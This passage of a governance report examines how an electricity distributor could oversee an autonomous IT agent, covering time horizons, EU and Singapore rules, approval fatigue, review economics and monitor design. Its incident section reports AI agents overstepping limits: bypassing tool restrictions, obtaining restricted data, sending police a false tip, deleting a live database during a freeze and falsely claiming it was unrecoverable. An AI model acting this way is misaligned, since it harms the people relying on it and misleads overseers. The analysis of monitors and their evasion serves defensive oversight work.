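The usual measure of an agent's ability is its time horizon. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, defines this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

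A time horizon of a work week describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can safely run unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent could make several days' worth of a technician's changes within one shift.

A 50% success rate is also far too low for a control room. At 80% success, the time horizons for everyday work are much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Faisal reports that the resulting horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's measurements were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

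The gap probably reflects the kind of task. METR's benchmark tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas real work often depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. System C does both kinds of work. It can check whether an update installed correctly, but only one technician may know whether an old folder still matters. Faisal reports that models also did worse than people on tasks that required judgement, although the newest models came much closer than those of a year earlier.

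An agent's reliability can also vary sharply between tasks of similar length. METR found that a GPT-5 agent working on tasks near the limit of its time horizon always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The distributor should therefore test System C repeatedly on each type of job and give it more freedom only on the types where it has a good record.

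### What the rules and guidance require for agents

The EU AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the provider describes before selling it, but an agent's purpose changes with each instruction. Although the general principles in the European Commission's draft guidelines do not mention agents, their paragraph on general-purpose AI fits agents well. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. If a supplier advertises an agent "for any task in your operations centre", the agent could therefore be high-risk even if the distributor only uses it to install updates.

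A provider can avoid this by describing concrete limits in all its materials, but a user might then exceed those limits with a single instruction. Suppose a controller tells System C to adjust System B's load-shedding thresholds for the evening peak. If that changes the agent's intended purpose, the distributor could take on a provider's obligations. It is unclear whether one instruction is enough, though the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain that may settle the question. Until then, the distributor has another reason to deny the agent access to System B. It should do this with a technical control, because a rule in the staff handbook depends on everyone remembering it.

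Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published a guidance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). IMDA considers automation bias a bigger concern as agents become more capable. It wants organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether that oversight is still effective.

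Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes a scheme with risk tiers. Tier 3 covers severe actions that are hard to reverse, such as changing permissions, and the agent cannot take them at all. This is stricter than requiring approval, which makes sense for permissions because a tired approver will sometimes grant an agent's request for wider access, and the agent can then do more damage without asking.

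Work elsewhere is less specific. In January 2026, NIST asked for comments on securing AI agents, including how to restrict the environments they run in and reverse their unwanted actions, but this consultation creates no duties. In a report the same month, the UK's ICO said that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they use agents. If System C suspends a technician's account on its own, the distributor cannot answer a complaint by blaming the agent or its supplier.

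### How people respond to an agent's requests

The best data on approval come from coding agents, which normally ask the user before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites a rate of 93%. As with override rates, the approval rate alone does not show how carefully people check. How often they stop a dangerous command is a better measure.

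Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use an AI agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A separate program that automatically checks each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the program missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

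The testers also became less careful as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If 17 overseers shared System C's 2,000 changes, each would handle about 118 in a shift, more than half of them after the fiftieth.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own systems at risk. Controllers who would have to deal with the consequences might do better. But the decline over time is a concern even for them, because a similar decline occurs in other monitoring work where real faults are rare.

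People seem to pay more attention when they see the whole task. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of those rejections may reflect a preference for another approach, so the 39% does not measure how many dangers users catch. Still, a technician who reads "delete the folder of old switching records to free space" is more likely to object than one who sees only the delete command, after thirty other requests that morning.

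Experience changes how people supervise agents. In its February study, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops or someone interrupts it.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring.

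The Decoder, a technology news site, is less impressed, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The rise from 5% to 9% is also weak evidence that people are catching harmful actions, given why users interrupted. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had enough help to continue alone.

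In Anthropic's August figures, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. At the distributor, enabling such a mode should require both the shift manager and the security team, and it should be logged as a safeguard bypass.

### Incidents in live systems

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes how Claude affected real websites and servers during tests and everyday use at the company. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, obtained restricted data and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and much less severe than that of the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal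 Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

In July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, so the consequences were small, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

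Coding agents have also destroyed data and interrupted services. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze on changes. The customer, Jason Lemkin, was working with the agent and noticed soon afterwards. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried the restore and it worked. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had deleted and recreated a working environment in December 2025, interrupting a cloud service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to an engineer's overly broad access rights rather than to the AI. Narrower access for the agent would have prevented the outage on either explanation.

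Anthropic also describes a near miss in its own systems. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A person who learned of the problem from the first failed job would have been too late to save many of the others.

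Detection time matters because an agent keeps making changes in the meantime. System C makes about 83 changes an hour. If staff discover a bad change after an hour, they have 83 later changes to check for knock-on effects. After two months they would have about 120,000. Most would be unrelated to the mistake, but staff would have to work out which ones, and the backups from before the mistake may no longer exist.

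### When review is worth its cost

The distributor needs a way to decide which of System C's actions deserve a person's time. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, *c* the chance that the overseer catches it, and *R* the cost of the review, including the delay. Review pays when

*p × L × c > R*

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. The following figures are hypothetical, except for the restart's catch rate, which comes from Anthropic's experiment.

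| | Routine restart of a server with a working backup | Deletion of the only copy of the switching records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Loss if harmful | €500 | €400,000 |
| Chance that the overseer catches it | 13.6% | 60% |
| Average loss prevented | €0.07 | €1,200 |
| Cost of review and delay | €4 for 3 minutes | €25 for 15 minutes |
| Does review pay? | No | Yes |

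Neither answer depends much on the exact numbers. Even a perfect overseer would prevent an average loss of only €0.50 per restart, so better training could not make reviewing restarts worthwhile. The deletion would be worth reviewing even if the overseer caught only 5% of harmful cases, because that would still prevent an average loss of €100.

If there is also an automated check, *c* should cover only errors that the overseer catches and the check misses. Suppose the check stops 89% of harmful deletions. If the overseer reviews the rest as carefully as in the table and catches 60% of them, the review prevents a further €132 on average and still saves more than it costs. If the overseer clicks through like the testers, who added six catches in 1,053, it prevents about €11 and costs more than it saves. A second signature is worth having only if the signer examines something the check doesn't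 cover, such as whether another copy of the records exists.

The catch rate also falls as requests accumulate. Each unnecessary approval request for a restart makes the overseer a little less likely to notice a dangerous deletion. Applying the formula to one action at a time leaves out this effect. If 1 in 1,000 of System C's changes were harmful and overseers caught 13.6% of them, requiring approval for every change would stop about one harmful change every four days. Overseers would spend roughly 370 hours for each harmful change they stopped, and most harmful changes would still go through.

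Using an average has drawbacks. The distributor may have no reliable estimate of *p* for an action the agent has never taken. The agent's errors may also be connected, since an agent that misunderstands one folder may delete the same folder on 50 servers. And some losses are too serious to weigh against staff time. The distributor should therefore require approval for any action that could endanger people or that it could not recover from financially, whatever the formula gives. It should also count related actions together, so that 50 small deletions need the same approval as one large one. Trading firms similarly compare the total of many small orders with the original order.

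### Four ways to oversee an agent

The formula helps compare four possible arrangements. The table treats System C as high-risk, but it may not be, in which case Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply to it. The staff times are based on the earlier figures and the assumption that an automated monitor refers 40 actions a day to a person, who spends six minutes on each.

| Arrangement | Staff time per day | Main weakness | Does it plausibly satisfy Article 14? |
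|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 100 hours | People approve out of habit | Only if they have the time to check and actually do so |
| A person approves actions above a certain risk | 4 hours for 16 irreversible changes | An action may be in the wrong tier | Yes, if someone can also stop the agent |
| Limits set in advance, with rollback | Little until something fails | Harm within the limits, or beyond the reach of rollback | Yes for reversible actions, if people also monitor the agent |
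| Automated monitors under human command | 4 hours for referred actions | The monitor may miss what the agent missed | Not if people only receive reports |

#### Approval of every action

Spain's AI supervisory agency generally recommends human approval of every action for high-risk systems. Such approval can prevent irreversible harm, which a stop function cannot undo. But Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a log showing that staff approved 97% of requests within seconds would not be evidence of that.

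Anthropic argues that lawmakers should not require approval of every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and gains from lighter rules, so its argument needs outside support. The earlier research on automation bias provides some, and it does not depend on any vendor's data. The distributor could hire enough staff to review every action properly, as a defender of universal approval might suggest, but System C would require 29 employees. Their main task would be approving a program's actions, and their reviews would probably get worse during each shift.

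#### Approval by risk tier

Tiers fit Article 14's requirement that oversight match the risks, and they follow Singapore's approach. However, actions that look harmless individually may be dangerous in combination. Changing a backup schedule and clearing old files are both routine, but doing them in the wrong order can remove the last good copy. The rules for assigning tiers therefore have to account for the agent's earlier actions as well as the current command. The agent should not control these rules, because it could misjudge whether an action is reversible and put an irreversible one in the lowest tier. The Replit agent was wrong about whether its own deletion was reversible.

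The distributor must also be able to prove that an approver had a real choice. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on the European Commission's Futurium forum, Phiri (2026) asks whether organisations could reconstruct months later what a person saw and whether that person could still have intervened. Another participant, Royce Priem, replies that some of these facts exist only at the time of the decision, so a company has to record them then. Each approval record for System C should therefore state whether a usable backup existed at the time of approval. These are forum users' views, not the Commission's, but an auditor would find such a record useful under any reading of the law.

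#### Limits and rollback

Limits set in advance work no matter how fast the agent acts. The distributor can cap how many servers System C may change in an hour and make it save a restore point before each change. If an update breaks ten servers, staff can restore them and lower the cap. These measures cover most of the agent's work with little effort, and Article 14 expressly includes reversal among the powers that overseers need.

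However, a limit does not stop a single harmful action that falls below the threshold, and rollback can only undo changes to the company's own systems. Restoring a server does not retrieve customer data that the agent has published or withdraw a false report to the police. In another near miss that Anthropic describes, Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive failed, but the automated check stopped it. The distributor should treat anything that leaves its network as irreversible.

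Staff also need to test restores on a fixed schedule, because they cannot be sure a restore point works until someone has restored from it. The agent's assessment of whether it works does not replace the test.

#### Automated monitors under human command

Monitoring by a second program is the only one of the four that can examine every action without slowing the agent much. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, reports that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats under its automated reviewer. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually receives an explanation and finds a narrower or safer way to do the work. Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, which is a sensible way to involve a person when the second program keeps blocking the agent.

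Anthropic analyzed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions with the automated check and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. When the safety company Apollo Research tested the check with cases designed to defeat it, the check missed 12% at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and changes to most of the distributor's control-room servers belong in that category.

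The legal objection to automated monitors is that Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons. Remy Wehrung argues in the Futurium discussion that automated supervisors could help with compliance by keeping human oversight available and effective. Mototsugu Shiraki replies that such a program can verify that a person took part but cannot supply the person's reasons if nobody recorded them. Both points are sound. The monitor can be one of the tools that Article 14 expects a provider to supply, as long as a trained person sees its alerts in time, can overrule it in either direction and can stop the agent. If people only receive a weekly summary, the monitor is replacing human oversight rather than supporting it.

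A technical objection is also that a monitor using the same underlying model as the agent may make the same mistake about what a folder contains. The distributor can reduce this risk by buying the monitor from a different supplier and by adding simple fixed rules, such as one that blocks the deletion of any folder without a second copy.

### A combined arrangement for System C

The four arrangements suit different parts of the agent's work, so the distributor would do best to combine them. Its 2,000 daily changes could divide like this:

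| Changes | Number per day | Oversight | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and reversible | 1,944 | Automated monitor, hourly limits and restore points | Spot checks |
| Referred by the monitor | 40 | A person decides within the hour | 4 hours |
| Irreversible | 16 | A person approves after 15 minutes' examination | 4 hours |
| Permissions, logs and System B's settings | 0 | The agent has no access | None |

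Two people on duty provide 12 productive hours, which leaves four for spot checks and trial restores. They can work during the day, because few deletions are urgent and the agent can hold them until morning. Actions the monitor refers at night should also wait unless delay would cause harm, in which case the on-call engineer decides. If the number of referred actions doubles, the distributor should slow the agent down before asking the same two people to work faster.

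For jobs with many steps, the overseer should approve the plan first, and System C should ask again if it departs from the plan. An approved plan to "install the October update on 40 test servers" would not cover a deletion that System C later identifies as necessary to make room. Approving the plan first keeps the number of requests small and shows the overseer what each action is for.

The distributor can measure the overseers' catch rate with planted requests, as it does for System A. At two a day, the overseers would complete the 59 trials in a month. If they miss many of the planted requests, the distributor should reduce the number of requests they review or give them better information before it lets System C take on more work.

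The stop function also needs a different design from System B's. Closing the program's window or halting one copy may leave other copies running, along with scripts and scheduled jobs that the agent started earlier. The stop should therefore withdraw the agent's credentials on every server, suspend its scheduled jobs and preserve its log. If an operation is unsafe to interrupt, such as a database repair, the stop should let it finish or roll it back. In a drill, staff should measure the time until the last server rejects the agent's commands, then search for jobs still running under its name.
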